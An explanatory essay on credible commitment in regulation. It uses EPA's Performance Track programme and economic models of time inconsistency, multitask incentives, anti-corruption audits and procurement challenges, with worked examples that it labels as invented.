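# Credible commitment in regulation when the regulator's beliefs change

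## What the overseer sees, promises and later believes

Credible commitment in regulation is a regulator's ability to make a promise or a threat that firms and officials have good reason to believe. This is difficult mainly because the regulator makes the promise before anyone has acted on it, but has to honour it after the firms have acted and the regulator has learned more. A firm that expects the regulator to go back on its word has less reason to behave well in the meantime. Economists have studied the problem in areas such as monetary policy, patents, elections and pollution control.

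The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a version of this problem with the National Environmental Performance Track, a voluntary programme it launched in June 2000. Facilities that joined had to stay in substantial compliance with the law, set environmental goals beyond what the law required, and report their progress every year. EPA also expected them to run an environmental management system, a standing set of procedures for preventing and catching problems such as leaks. In return, according to *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014), EPA gave members low priority for routine inspections, which are visits made without a specific reason to suspect a violation. It also let them file some air pollution reports less often, and let large producers of hazardous waste store it for two or sometimes three times the normal period. Some 783 facilities joined over the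 life of the programme.

In 2006 an advocacy group, the Environmental Integrity Project, pointed to fourteen members of the programme that appeared to have broken federal environmental law at least six times in three years. EPA's own Inspector General reported in 2007 that only two of thirty facilities it assessed had met all their commitments. EPA disputed much of this, replying that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that members had met over half of them. But in March 2009 a new Administrator, Lisa Jackson, halted the programme. She wrote in EPA's *Next Steps for the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009) that it dated from "a different era" and that members of Congress and others had asked her to pause and reconsider. Nine days later EPA (2009) wrote to members, thanking them for their "good faith efforts" and telling them that their low inspection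 priority had ended.

The stakes were modest, and it would be a mistake to read the episode as a great betrayal. EPA had estimated savings that work out at about $1,350 per facility a year, and in a 2006 survey regulatory incentives came last of twelve possible reasons for joining. Worries about staff time probably played a part in the closure too, as Coglianese and Nash note. What makes the case useful is its order of moves, which it shares with the economic models of accountability:

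1. The overseer (here EPA) announces an accountability rule, a statement of which reward or sanction follows each thing it may observe.
2. The agent (here a facility) acts. Some of what it does is visible activity, such as publishing goals. Some may be hidden misconduct, such as skipping maintenance, which the overseer sees only sometimes or never.
3. Evidence arrives, from inspections, complaints, accidents or audits.
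4. The overseer responds.

The overseer rewards visible activity because the reward can also discourage the hidden misconduct. Whether it does depends on what agents at step 2 expect to happen at step 4.

### Commitment, discretion and time inconsistency

An overseer has commitment if it can fix the rule at step 1 and be bound by it at step 4. Without commitment it has discretion, which means the announcement at step 1 doesn't bind it and it does whatever looks best once the agent has acted. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when the overseer announces it but no longer best when the overseer has to carry it out.

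*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its standard form. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they can see that once houses are standing, the government will find dams and levees worth their cost. So people build houses there unless the law forbids it, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

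Nobody in this example learns anything new, since the government knew from the start what floods and levees cost. Its goals never changed, and it isn't short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott insist that policymakers get into this position without being "stupid or evil", by choosing the best action available at each moment.

The algebra is short. Let S measure how well things turn out by the government's own standards, let x be what people do first, and let π be the policy the government carries out afterwards. People look ahead, so x depends on the π they expect. Stripped of the terms that do not matter here, Kydland and Prescott's condition for the best policy under commitment is

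∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0.

Under discretion, x already lies in the past when the government chooses, so the government solves only

∂S/∂π = 0.

The missing term is the influence of expected policy on earlier behaviour. The two answers are the same only if that influence is zero, or if the government is indifferent at the margin to what people did. Neither condition holds in the flood plain example. In the other short example, patents, the government promises a reward rather than a refusal. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy looking forward is to deny the inventor the patent.

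A time-consistent rule is one that the overseer still wants to follow at every later point, whatever has happened. Time consistency makes a rule believable but does not make the rule good. For example, "build levees wherever there are houses" is a bad rule even though it is time-consistent.

So an overseer may want to drop a promise even when it has learned nothing. In real cases it has usually learned something too, and its goals may also have changed, as they can under a new administration. EPA plausibly had all these reasons to drop its promise in 2009, so the case is not a clean test of the theory.

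### How evidence changes a belief

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The probability before the evidence is the prior and the probability after it is the posterior. Take some invented numbers. An overseer thinks that 70 of every 100 facilities are careful and 30 are careless. An inspector finds a violation at 10% of careful facilities and at 40% of careless ones. If inspectors visited all 100, they would find violations at 7 careful facilities and 12 careless ones, 19 in all. So a facility with a violation is careful with probability 7/19, or about 37%. Written as a formula:

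P(careful | violation) = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30) ≈ 0.37.

A clean inspection moves the belief the other way, to 63/81, or about 78%.

The overseer's belief changes because of the gap between 10% and 40%. Evidence that careful and careless facilities produce equally often leaves the prior unchanged. This matters when the overseer judges facilities by their visible activity. Coglianese and Nash could find no proof that Performance Track members were top environmental performers. Members stood out most for their readiness to engage with government and community groups. If that is right, membership was decent evidence of outgoing management but weak evidence of low pollution.

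The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs (19% and 81%), is the original 70%. When it makes a promise, an overseer with sound beliefs therefore cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower its belief on average. It can predict that its belief will change, and work out beforehand what it would believe after each possible result.

### Type, conduct and the world

The overseer in this example learns about the agent's type, a lasting trait such as honesty, carefulness or an unusually high cost of complying. It can also learn what the agent did, or facts about the world, such as how costly compliance is for everybody or how dangerous a technology is. Any of these can make the overseer regret a promise, but the reasons and the consequences for the agent differ.

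Learning about conduct is the easiest kind of learning to reconcile with a promise, because the rule is about conduct. If any facility caught in a serious violation loses its reward under the rule, an overseer that finds a violation and withdraws the reward is keeping its word. This also strengthens the incentive, since the agent could have avoided the penalty by behaving differently. Suggestive but inconclusive evidence is harder to reconcile with the promise, as with the violations that members "appear" to have committed.

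News about a firm's type is harder to handle. A facility may have done everything the rule required, but other evidence may show that it is run by people the overseer would not have chosen to trust. The overseer then wants to inspect it more often, despite having promised to inspect it less. Withholding that reward would be sensible protection against future harm, but it would also show other firms that they might not be rewarded even if they meet the conditions.

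When the overseer learns something about the world, the news is not evidence against any particular agent, and it typically affects all of them at once. Suppose a chemical that everyone thought harmless proves toxic. The best rule changes, and a firm that spent money to qualify under the old one loses out through no fault of its own. Jackson's "different era" was a reason of this sort, at least on its face.

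A single piece of evidence often bears on several questions at once. A spill may mean that the operator was careless, that an inspection was skipped, or that the process is more hazardous than engineers had believed. The overseer has to judge how likely each explanation is, and if it misjudges, it can punish a firm for bad luck or excuse it for negligence.

### Planned revision and abandonment

A committed overseer can respond to what it learns. Kydland and Prescott say in a footnote that their argument still holds under uncertainty if each decision is a function of what people can observe. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* similarly explains that a rule may prescribe one course of action in all circumstances or different responses to different circumstances, as long as it settles those responses in advance.

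An overseer breaks a commitment only by abandoning a rule, not by changing it in response to evidence in a way announced beforehand. "Low inspection priority for three years, ending at once if an inspector confirms a serious violation" is a conditional promise, and the firm can take the condition into account before it spends anything. The practical test is whether an agent reading the rule at step 1 could have worked out what would follow from a given piece of evidence at step 4. A clause that lets the overseer change anything for any reason fails this test because it leaves the outcome to the overseer's discretion.

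Performance Track had some of each. Members had to reapply every three years, and EPA ended the membership of facilities that did not file their annual reports on time. It also warned that a facility making no progress towards its goals "may" lose its place, which is a loose condition. The 2009 closure, however, applied to all 547 remaining members regardless of their records, and it came before the reviews that might have justified it. The memorandum that halted the programme promised a new advisory group, and an evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, was still under way. In a planned revision, EPA would have waited for the evaluation and stated beforehand which findings would end the programme.

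The form of the promise made some difference to how it ended. Low inspection priority rested on internal EPA memoranda, and EPA cancelled it immediately in its March letter. EPA's *Notice To Terminate the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009) made that change public in May, two months after members had lost the benefit. In the March letter, EPA also told members to give up their other regulatory incentives "in accordance with the provisions" of the relevant regulations. By the end of June, EPA had told its staff that those incentives had ended too.

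### Sanctioning and selecting

An overseer can use the power to reward and remove either to influence conduct (sanctioning) or to keep good types and drop bad ones (selecting). The distinction comes from the study of elections, where the electorate is the overseer. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) calls one person accountable to another if the first is obliged to act on the second's behalf and the second can reward or sanction the first for it. This definition does not specify whether the power is used for sanctioning or selecting.

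Without commitment, selecting tends to crowd out sanctioning. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows this in a model with two terms of office and an election between them. The politician chooses how much effort to make, and the voter sees only the resulting public goods, which depend on effort, on the politician's type and on luck. After the election, the officeholder has nothing left to win and makes the least effort possible. The voter knows this, so he gains nothing by rewarding past effort and keeps the incumbent only if she is now likelier than her challenger to be a good type. An overseer who treated the facilities above this way would drop one with a violation (37% likely to be careful) for an untried one (70%) and keep one with a clean inspection (78%). The politician still has a reason to work, because good results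 make her look able. But this incentive is a by-product of the voter's search for talent, and nobody has set it at the level that would best deter misconduct.

The two aims can also conflict. Suppose, with invented figures again, that at low effort an able politician delivers 10 units of public goods and a weak one 4, while at high effort they deliver 12 and 10. High effort is better for the voter today, but it shrinks the gap between the types from 6 units to 2, which ordinary luck can easily hide. Ashworth and colleagues prove that the conflict arises when effort makes up for low ability in this way. When effort widens the gap, stronger incentives also help the voter select able politicians.

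Selection can achieve a good deal over time. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study a long series of voters who each care only about the current period, and politicians who are either good types, who always work, or opportunists, who may shirk. When effort is burdensome enough, monitoring poor enough or politicians impatient enough that voters cannot keep opportunists working all the time, every equilibrium still ends with a good type in office permanently, because voters eventually replace each opportunist. When voters can keep opportunists working, steady effort is possible from the start, but in some equilibria shirking never stops. Selection depends on a supply of replacements, some of them good, and on replacement being easy. Regulators often have neither. EPA could take a plant off its list of members, but the plant would go on operating under EPA's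 supervision, and its managers would still need a reason to behave.

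## When rewarding visible activity reduces hidden misconduct

Even if the overseer can fully commit to rewarding visible activity, the reward can fail to reduce hidden misconduct because it depends on the activity, not on the misconduct. It could reduce misconduct in three ways. It could draw money or time into visible activity, leaving less to misuse. It could give the agent something to lose if misconduct comes to light. Visible activity may also leave evidence that makes misconduct easier to find, such as invoices or accounts from users who know what they received.

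### Something to lose

The standard source for the idea that good pay can keep officials honest is Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). In their problem, a government chooses an enforcer's pay in each of two periods, given the value of a bribe and the chance of catching an enforcer who takes one.

A stripped-down version shows the arithmetic. An officer earns w and could earn v in another job. A bribe is worth b to him. If he takes it, the government finds out with probability p, and he then keeps the bribe but loses the job. So the bribe gains him b and costs him p(w − v) on average, and he stays honest if

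w − v ≥ b/p.

If the bribe is 10 and the chance of detection is 20%, the job has to pay 50 more than the officer's alternative to deter bribe-taking. The premium is five times the bribe because an officer who takes the bribe would be caught only one time in five.

With two periods, the government needs the full premium of 50 in the second. In the first, the officer already has that future 50 to lose, and a 20% chance of losing it offsets the bribe of 10. If we ignore interest, the government can therefore pay the ordinary wage in the first period and add the whole premium in the second. It can recover the premium by charging an entrance fee, since a job that pays 50 more than any other is worth up to 50 to whoever gets it. The fee works only if officers have the money at the start and trust the government not to dismiss them on a pretext before paying the premium, as they can under full commitment.

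A reward for visible activity can serve as the premium, but only if the overseer must withdraw it after finding misconduct. If a firm receives a subsidy for each safety report, whatever inspectors find at the plant, the subsidy gives it no reason to avoid misconduct. The reward must also be worth more than the effort of earning it, because the firm loses only the difference when the reward is withdrawn. Even with perfect commitment and inspectors who caught every case, the modest savings from EPA's Performance Track could not have outweighed a gain of $5,000 a year from skipping maintenance.

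The chance of detection matters as much as the premium. If records raise it from 20% to 40%, the premium the government needs falls from 50 to 25. Visible activity can help because it gives other people something to check. A clinic's patients can contradict its report that it treated 500 of them, but perhaps nobody outside a firm can contradict its report that managers reviewed the maintenance schedule. So the government needs records that the agent can't simply write for itself.

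### Activity that displaces theft and honest work

Using up the agent's money or time works differently, because it can reduce misconduct even if the overseer never catches anyone. But it can also reduce honest work that the overseer doesn't see. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An official divides a budget of 1 between visible activity a, unseen honest work h and diversion m, which is money he steals. His payoff is

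r·a + 0.2·ln h + 0.3·ln m,

where r is the reward per unit of visible activity. The logarithms mean that the first bit of unseen work or theft is worth a great deal to him and each further bit is worth less. He may value unseen work because he takes some pride in it, for example.

He moves money to wherever the next unit is worth most to him. Without visible activity, he sets h = 0.4 and m = 0.6, where another unit of either is worth 0.5 to him (0.2/0.4 and 0.3/0.6). So a reward r of 0.5 or less per unit of visible activity changes nothing. If r is above 0.5, he cuts h and m until the last unit of each is worth r, which gives h = 0.2/r and m = 0.3/r, and he puts the rest of the money into visible activity.

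| Reward r | Visible activity a | Unseen honest work h | Diversion m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Doubling the reward for visible activity from 0.5 to 1 halves both theft and unseen honest work, because the official has no reason to fund that activity only with money he would otherwise have stolen. An overseer who looked only at visible results would see a clear success, as would an auditor who measured only theft.

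Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the general theory of paying for one task when the agent has several. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The same could happen at an AI company if staff write safety documents for publication in hours they would otherwise have spent on unreported testing.

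In their model, suppose the overseer can measure task 1 but not task 2. Let B₁ and B₂ be what a little more of each task is worth to the overseer. Let C₂₂ be how fast the agent's marginal cost of task 2 rises as he does more of it, and C₁₂ how much a little more of task 1 adds to that marginal cost. The best reward for task 1 is then

B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂),

divided by a positive term that grows with the noise in the measurement and the agent's dislike of risk. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that the agent drops for each extra unit of task 1. So the expression is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the displaced work is valuable enough, the best reward is zero or even negative.

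In the budget example, each extra unit of visible activity reduces unseen honest work by 0.4 units and theft by 0.6. Ignoring the cost of the reward and assuming stolen money is worth nothing to the overseer, a higher reward is worthwhile if a unit of visible activity is worth more than 0.4 units of unseen work. Doubling the reward from 0.5 to 1 would halve theft, but an overseer who valued unseen work three times as highly as visible activity would still lose, because the reward would add 0.5 units of visible activity and remove unseen work worth 0.6 units of it.

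Rewarding measured work can also increase unmeasured work. If C₁₂ is negative, measured work makes unmeasured work easier, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a larger reward. For example, an engineer who has to open a machine to fill in a public maintenance log may find it easy to fix an unrelated fault while she is there. Whether the two kinds of work compete or help each other depends on the facts of the job, and an overseer needs some idea of the answer before it sets a reward.

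Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best reward for the measured task is zero. The job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the agent can move his attention freely between tasks. A home remodelling contractor on a fixed fee will still do some careful work and divide his time as the homeowner asks. If offered a bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his attention into speed. This could explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. The result depends on the strong assumption that attention moves this freely. In the budget example, unseen work shrinks but never disappears.

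Some evidence supports the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives. This is the pattern they would expect. But those studies are about how firms organise selling, and they don't measure how much honest work a regulator's reward would displace.

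An overseer can also encourage a task by making competing tasks less attractive. Suppose that in the budget example the reward stays at 0.5, but the risk of detection reduces the weight on theft in the official's payoff from 0.3 to 0.1. He then chooses a = 0.4, h = 0.4 and m = 0.2. Theft falls further than it did when the reward doubled, and unseen honest work doesn't fall at all. A reward that deters theft by giving the official something to lose, or that exposes theft, can therefore reduce it without reducing honest work, while a reward that only draws money away from every other use reduces both.

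### When the unseen work is finding out whether a project is any good

In politics, the displaced work can be especially important. *Do Elections Lead to Informed Public Decisions?* (Swank and Visser, 2003) models a politician who can design a project, examine its likely consequences and then decide whether to build it. Voters see whether she built it, but only sometimes see how it turned out. If she built nothing, they can't tell whether she examined a bad project and dropped it or never designed one.

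Voters reward politicians for building because re-electing those who built nothing would reward idleness. But a politician who examines a project and finds it harmful must then build it anyway or lose office. Examination can only hurt her chances, so she will do it only if she cares enough about the public interest. Suppose, for illustration, that a project's net benefit is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 4. Building every project without examining it yields an average benefit of 1. Examining each project and dropping the harmful third would raise the average to about 1.33, counting dropped projects as zero. Rewarding building does nothing to encourage the examination needed for that gain.

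This result also complicates the case for giving officials more to lose. A more valuable office deters bribery by giving a politician more reason to fear exposure, but Swank and Visser find that politicians who are too keen on re-election avoid examining their policies. Raising the value of office may therefore also discourage a politician from finding out that her flagship project is a mistake.

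In Swank and Visser's model, politicians serve the public better when voters are more likely to see how projects turn out, so independent media and opposition parties can help. Separating the tasks may also help. Swank and Visser point to bodies such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Dutch CPB, an economic policy institute, which produce information somewhat independently of politicians. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, where the work allows it. The overseer can then reward the first job strongly without drawing effort away from the second.

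### When the visible activity carries the misconduct

So far, visible activity has competed with theft for the same money. In some settings, however, the official can steal only through visible activity. For example, he approves a road, and the builder pays him a share of the contract.

In a variant of the invented example, an accountant guards the cash, so the official can't divert any directly. He splits the budget between visible projects a and unseen honest work h, and builders pay him a kickback of 0.1 for every unit spent on projects. His payoff is now (r + 0.1)·a + 0.2·ln h, so he sets h = 0.2/(r + 0.1). If the overseer raises the reward for visible projects, r, from 0.4 to 0.9, spending on them rises from 0.6 to 0.8, kickbacks rise from 0.06 to 0.08, and unseen honest work falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The higher reward therefore increases theft while making the visible results look better.

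Rewarding visible projects can reduce total theft even when the projects bring kickbacks. If the official could still divert cash on the terms of the first example, each extra unit of projects would replace 0.6 of direct theft and add only 0.1 of kickbacks, so total theft would fall. The overseer therefore has to compare the misconduct that each unit of visible activity brings with the misconduct it displaces. Where other controls have already stopped most direct theft, visible projects can displace little of it, so rewarding them is more likely to do harm.

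Misconduct can also be a way to produce the visible result. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to statewide test questions to improve her performance rating. A stronger reward for test scores would have given her more reason to cheat.

*Accountability to Contain Corruption in Procurement Tenders* (Caillaud and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2019) cites a study for the European Commission that put the loss from corrupt projects at 29% of project value in urban utility construction and 20% in road and rail. The study also estimated the probability of corruption in airport runway projects at 37% to 53%. These figures are rough because the study relied on warning signs rather than proven cases, but they suggest that an overseer who rewarded officials simply for building more could fund a good deal of corruption.

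### Why the best rule may tolerate some theft

Lambert-Mogiliansky (2015), in *Social accountability to contain corruption*, asks what rule for reappointing officials would work best. A public official divides a budget among several services and can divert some of the money. An overseer decides whether to reappoint him but can punish him only so much, so no rule can prevent all theft in all circumstances. She finds that the best rule is somewhat lenient, even if citizens know everything about the official's situation. An earlier version, *Social Accountability* (2014), describes this rule as a departure from the principle of zero tolerance.

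Another invented example shows why a limit on penalties leads to leniency. An official runs ten services with a budget of 1 each. Keeping his office is worth 6.5 to him, and losing it is the harshest penalty he can face. Under zero tolerance he loses office if he steals anything, so he steals all 10, which is worth more to him than the office. If the overseer instead tolerates theft from up to four services, he can steal 4 and keep an office worth 6.5. That gives him 10.5, which is more than the 10 he would get by stealing everything and losing office. The lenient rule therefore reduces theft from 10 to 4. A limit of three would be too strict, because staying within it would give him only 9.5.

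The right amount of leniency depends partly on how much he could steal. If only five of the services had money he could divert, he could steal at most 5, and zero tolerance would work because the threat of dismissal would be enough on its own.

Citizens usually don't know the official's circumstances. In that case, the best of the common rules that Lambert-Mogiliansky compares is random verification within a subset of services that the overseer announces beforehand. Under this rule, citizens check one service drawn from the subset, then renew the official's mandate if they find no diversion and revoke it if they do.

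Telling an official which services nobody will check can reduce theft. Suppose the overseer can check only one of the same ten services. If it draws from all ten, each theft gains the official 1 and adds a one-in-ten chance of losing an office worth 6.5, an expected loss of 0.65, so he steals from all ten. If the overseer announces that it will draw from six named services, the expected loss from each theft among those six rises to 6.5/6, or about 1.08, so he leaves them alone and steals only from the other four. With seven named services, the expected loss falls to 0.93, and he goes back to stealing from all ten. The overseer has to announce the list, because an official who didn't know which six were on it would face the same one-in-ten risk for every service. Governments do use random checks on a large scale. Brazil's programme began in 2003 and had covered 1,949 municipalities when *Do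 Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* examined its effects.

A fixed list cannot adapt when circumstances vary. In a year when the official could steal from only five services, an overseer who knew which five would protect them all, but a list drawn up without that knowledge may leave some out.

Lambert-Mogiliansky also reports that most common rules make little use of hard information about which services the official delivered, even when the overseer has it. This weakens the case for basing the reward on visible activity but doesn't rule it out, since the finding concerns a particular class of rules and a limited penalty. Still, an overseer with good data on visible activity shouldn't assume that a rule built on those data will reduce theft much.

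The official's account of his own record doesn't help the overseer by itself, because an honest official and a thief would both claim to have delivered everything. The overseer can learn more when the official has to defend his record in public and the users of the services can answer him. Their complaints are "cheap talk", meaning that users lose nothing by making them and offer no proof, but they are still useful because users know what they received. In the ten-service example, if the official falsely claims to have funded a clinic and its patients object, the overseer can use its one check on the clinic. His risk of being caught in that lie then rises from one in six, or from zero if the clinic was off the list, to near certainty.

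Lambert-Mogiliansky finds that, with such complaints, the outcome can come close to what a fully informed overseer would achieve, even if the overseer has observed nothing. That outcome still includes some theft because penalties remain limited. It also depends on users knowing what the official claims to have given them. Patients will notice if the clinic is closed, but they may not notice that its new equipment cost twice what it should have. Lambert-Mogiliansky suggests that a well-designed online complaints platform could put the idea into practice.

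### Letting a rival choose what to check

Competitors are often better able than users to spot a problem in a technical document. Caillaud and Lambert-Mogiliansky study a public officer who writes the specifications for a complex project for citizens who can't write them themselves. He may tailor the project to a favoured firm in return for a bribe. Two firms then bid. Each sophisticated feature the project requires costs a firm an extra c if the firm lacks the technology for it. Adding a feature that only the favoured firm has the technology for therefore raises the rival's cost and the favoured firm's profit.

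The citizens commit beforehand to a procedure in which the officer has to justify one of the project's n specifications, since justifying all of them would cost too much. If he can't justify it, he suffers a penalty worth L, and the citizens run a new tender without the favoured firm.

First, suppose a random draw picks the specification. Take a case in which the two firms would tie on an honest project, so that the favoured firm would make no profit. If the officer distorts one specification, the firm gains c unless the draw lands on it, which happens one time in n. The gain is worth c(n − 1)/n on average and the penalty costs L/n. So this distortion doesn't pay if

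L > (n − 1)c,

and Caillaud and Lambert-Mogiliansky prove that the same threshold deters every other distortion too. For a project with 20 specifications and a cost of €1 million per feature, the penalty would have to exceed €19 million, far more than most officers could lose by being fired. As L falls below the threshold, corruption appears first in cases where the favoured firm would not have made a profit honestly. A firm that expects a good profit from an honest tender has that profit to lose, just as Becker and Stigler's officer has his premium.

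If the rival firm chooses which specification to question, the required penalty falls to

L > s·c,

where s is the number of features that the rival can supply cheaply and the favoured firm can't. If s is 3, a penalty above €3 million is enough, whether the project has 20 specifications or 200. The rival knows both firms' strengths, so it can ignore everything that doesn't help its competitor. It also has a good reason to look, since it expects to profit from a new tender that excludes the favoured firm.

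The extreme case is a favoured firm that is at least as good as its rival on every feature, so that s is zero. Suppose two features of the honest project already favour the firm, giving it a profit of €2 million, and the officer adds a third. If nobody notices, the firm's profit rises to €3 million. But the rival now has three suspicious features it could challenge. It has a one in three chance of picking the false one, in which case the firm loses the contract. On average the firm earns two thirds of €3 million, the same €2 million it would have made honestly, so even a tiny penalty makes the distortion unprofitable.

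A stronger rival makes corruption harder to prevent. When the rival has strengths of its own, the officer can distort the project both by adding features that suit the favoured firm and by leaving out features that suit the rival, so the rival has to divide its suspicion between the two kinds of distortion.

The basic model assumes that an honest officer can always justify his choices and that the rival is not part of the scheme. Firms that have competed for years know each other well enough to spot a tailored specification, but this familiarity may also help them take turns winning contracts. The World Bank's procurement guidelines already include parts of the procedure. They let bidders challenge a tender document and require the borrower to give enough information in reply. Such a complaint may lead the borrower to change the specification, but Caillaud and Lambert-Mogiliansky note that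 neither the officer nor the favoured firm then faces a sanction.

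## Why the overseer wants to withdraw the reward afterwards

The rules described so far reduce misconduct only if the overseer does what it announced. Often it won't want to, partly because of the expense. Also, if a reward makes every agent behave well, the overseer can't tell honest agents from dishonest ones by how they act. An overseer that cares which kind it is rewarding may then no longer want to pay.

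The overseer has a reason to withdraw a reward when its value to the overseer depends on who receives it. A cash bonus costs the same whoever receives it, but lighter inspection, a permit for a hazardous process or another term in office does more damage if the recipient is dishonest. The EPA's low inspection priority was a reward of this kind, since it saved inspectors' time at careful facilities but gave problems at careless ones more time to develop.

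### Honest and dishonest firms

In this invented example, an overseer supervises 100 firms. It believes 60 are honest and 40 dishonest, but it can't tell which are which. Honest firms always take a certain visible safety measure. A dishonest firm can take it only by giving up its misconduct, which costs the firm 1, so it takes the measure only if it expects a reward worth at least 1.

The reward is a period of light inspection, worth 2 to any firm. Giving it to an honest firm gains the overseer 1. Giving it to a dishonest firm costs the overseer 4, because the firm will later exploit the lack of inspections. If μ is the probability that a firm which took the measure is honest, the overseer pays willingly when

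μ − 4(1 − μ) ≥ 0,

which means when μ is at least 0.8.

Suppose the overseer promises to reward every firm that takes the measure, and the firms believe it. All 40 dishonest firms comply, since a reward of 2 exceeds their cost of 1, and misconduct stops. But the overseer sees 100 compliant firms and still thinks each has a 60% chance of being honest. It would gain 60 and lose 160 by rewarding them all, so it would rather reward none. Dishonest firms that foresee this won't comply.

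Never giving the reward isn't a stable policy for the overseer either. If dishonest firms expected no reward, only honest firms would take the measure, and the overseer would then want to reward every firm that did.

Under discretion, 15 of the 40 dishonest firms (37.5%) comply. That makes 75 compliant firms, of which 60 are honest, so μ is exactly 0.8 and the overseer doesn't mind whether it pays. It pays half the time, which makes the expected reward 1, so dishonest firms don't mind whether they comply. If more than 15 of them complied, the overseer would stop paying and they would no longer want to comply. If fewer did, it would pay every time and more would comply. The other 25 dishonest firms continue their misconduct.

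Giving the reward half the time may reflect firms' uncertainty rather than a random choice by the overseer. Firms may not know who will be in charge when the reward falls due, and may think that person is equally likely to honour the promise or drop it.

Now suppose the overseer can bind itself to reward half of all compliant firms, chosen at random. The expected reward is again 1, so dishonest firms are indifferent between complying and not, and the example assumes that they comply. (Promising to reward 51% would make them prefer to comply, for a slightly larger loss to the overseer.) All 100 firms take the measure and misconduct stops. The overseer gains 30 from rewarding 30 honest firms and loses 80 from rewarding 20 dishonest ones, a net loss of 50, or 0.5 per firm. Under discretion, its gains and losses from rewards cancelled out, but 25 firms misbehaved. The commitment is therefore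 worthwhile if the overseer loses more than 50/25 = 2 from each act of misconduct.

The overseer rewards half of the compliant firms under both commitment and discretion. Under commitment it keeps doing so no matter how many dishonest firms comply, while under discretion it would stop as soon as a sixteenth dishonest firm complied. Once the firms have complied, the overseer is tempted to break its promise because doing so would save it the 50.

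### When the overseer trusts the firms less

Suppose instead that the overseer believes only 40 of the 100 firms are honest. The same reasoning gives the figures in the right-hand column.

| | 60 honest firms | 40 honest firms |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest firms that comply under discretion | 15 of 40 | 10 of 60 |
| Firms that misbehave under discretion | 25 | 50 |
| Net cost of a binding promise to pay half the time | 50 | 100 |
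| Cost per act of misconduct prevented | 2 | 2 |

Only one dishonest firm in six now complies under discretion, because fewer are needed to bring the honest share of compliant firms down to 80%. The temptation to renege doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 per firm. But the commitment also prevents twice as much misconduct, so it is still worthwhile whenever an act of misconduct causes a loss of more than 2.

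The threshold stays the same because the promise changes the behaviour only of dishonest firms that would otherwise have misbehaved. For the overseer, the honest firms and the few dishonest ones that comply under discretion cancel out. Each additional dishonest firm gets the reward half the time, and the overseer loses 4 when it does, for an average loss of 2. In general, the threshold is the overseer's loss from rewarding a dishonest firm, multiplied by the firm's cost of complying and divided by the reward's value to the firm.

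In this example, bad news about an industry's honesty makes a promise harder to keep, even though keeping it is still just as worthwhile. Regulators could easily mistake this difficulty for a sign that the promise isn't worth keeping, since a regulator that has just lost faith in an industry will feel that its promise was foolish. If the news is instead that at least 80 of the 100 firms are honest, the overseer is willing to reward every compliant firm even when all of them comply, so it doesn't need to commit.

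### The most accurate reward and the most effective one

An overseer that doesn't care about type has a related problem if it wants to reward exactly those who behaved well. Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, study an agent who either complies or doesn't, at a private cost, and an overseer who sees only a noisy score. The overseer commits to a cut-off and rewards every score above it. If the reward is worth r, the agent complies when the cost is no more than

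r × [P(reward if compliant) − P(reward if not)].

The cut-off that produces the most compliance maximizes the difference between a compliant agent's chance of earning the reward and a non-compliant agent's chance. This cut-off is the score that both kinds of agent are equally likely to produce.

Is that cut-off also the most accurate? Suppose the overseer raises it very slightly. Compliance hardly changes, because it is already at its peak, so what matters is who loses the reward. Let π be the share of agents who comply and g the density of scores at the cut-off, which is the same for both groups. The change wrongly refuses πg compliant agents and rightly refuses (1 − π)g others. The net effect on accuracy is

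(1 − 2π)g,

which is zero only if exactly half of all agents comply. If more than half do, a more lenient rule is more accurate, and if fewer than half do, a stricter one is. Patty and Penn prove that the two aims almost never call for the same cut-off, in the sense that the cost distributions for which they do are a negligible fraction of all those possible.

Penn and Patty's later paper, *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025), gives a numerical example. The reward is worth 4, the cost of complying averages 0.5, and scores average 1 for those who comply and 0 for those who don't. Without any reward, 16% would comply. The paper reports the results for the cut-offs at −0.26 and −1.55, and the other two rows of the table follow from the same assumptions.

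| Scores that earn the reward | Compliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (most compliance) | 98% | 69% |
| Above −0.26 (most accurate rule that favours high scores) | 91% | 85% |
| Above −0.63 (no commitment) | 76% | 78% |
| Below −1.55 (most accurate rule of all) | 7% | 87% |

The rule with the highest compliance refuses the reward to 31% of those who comply. Since nearly everybody complies, an agent with a score of 0 has complied with a probability of about 97%, yet the rule refuses it the reward. An overseer that decided afterwards would reward any agent that had more likely than not complied. Once agents expect this, compliance falls by 22 percentage points (the "no commitment" row), and the overseer is less accurate than it could have been with a slightly stricter rule fixed in advance.

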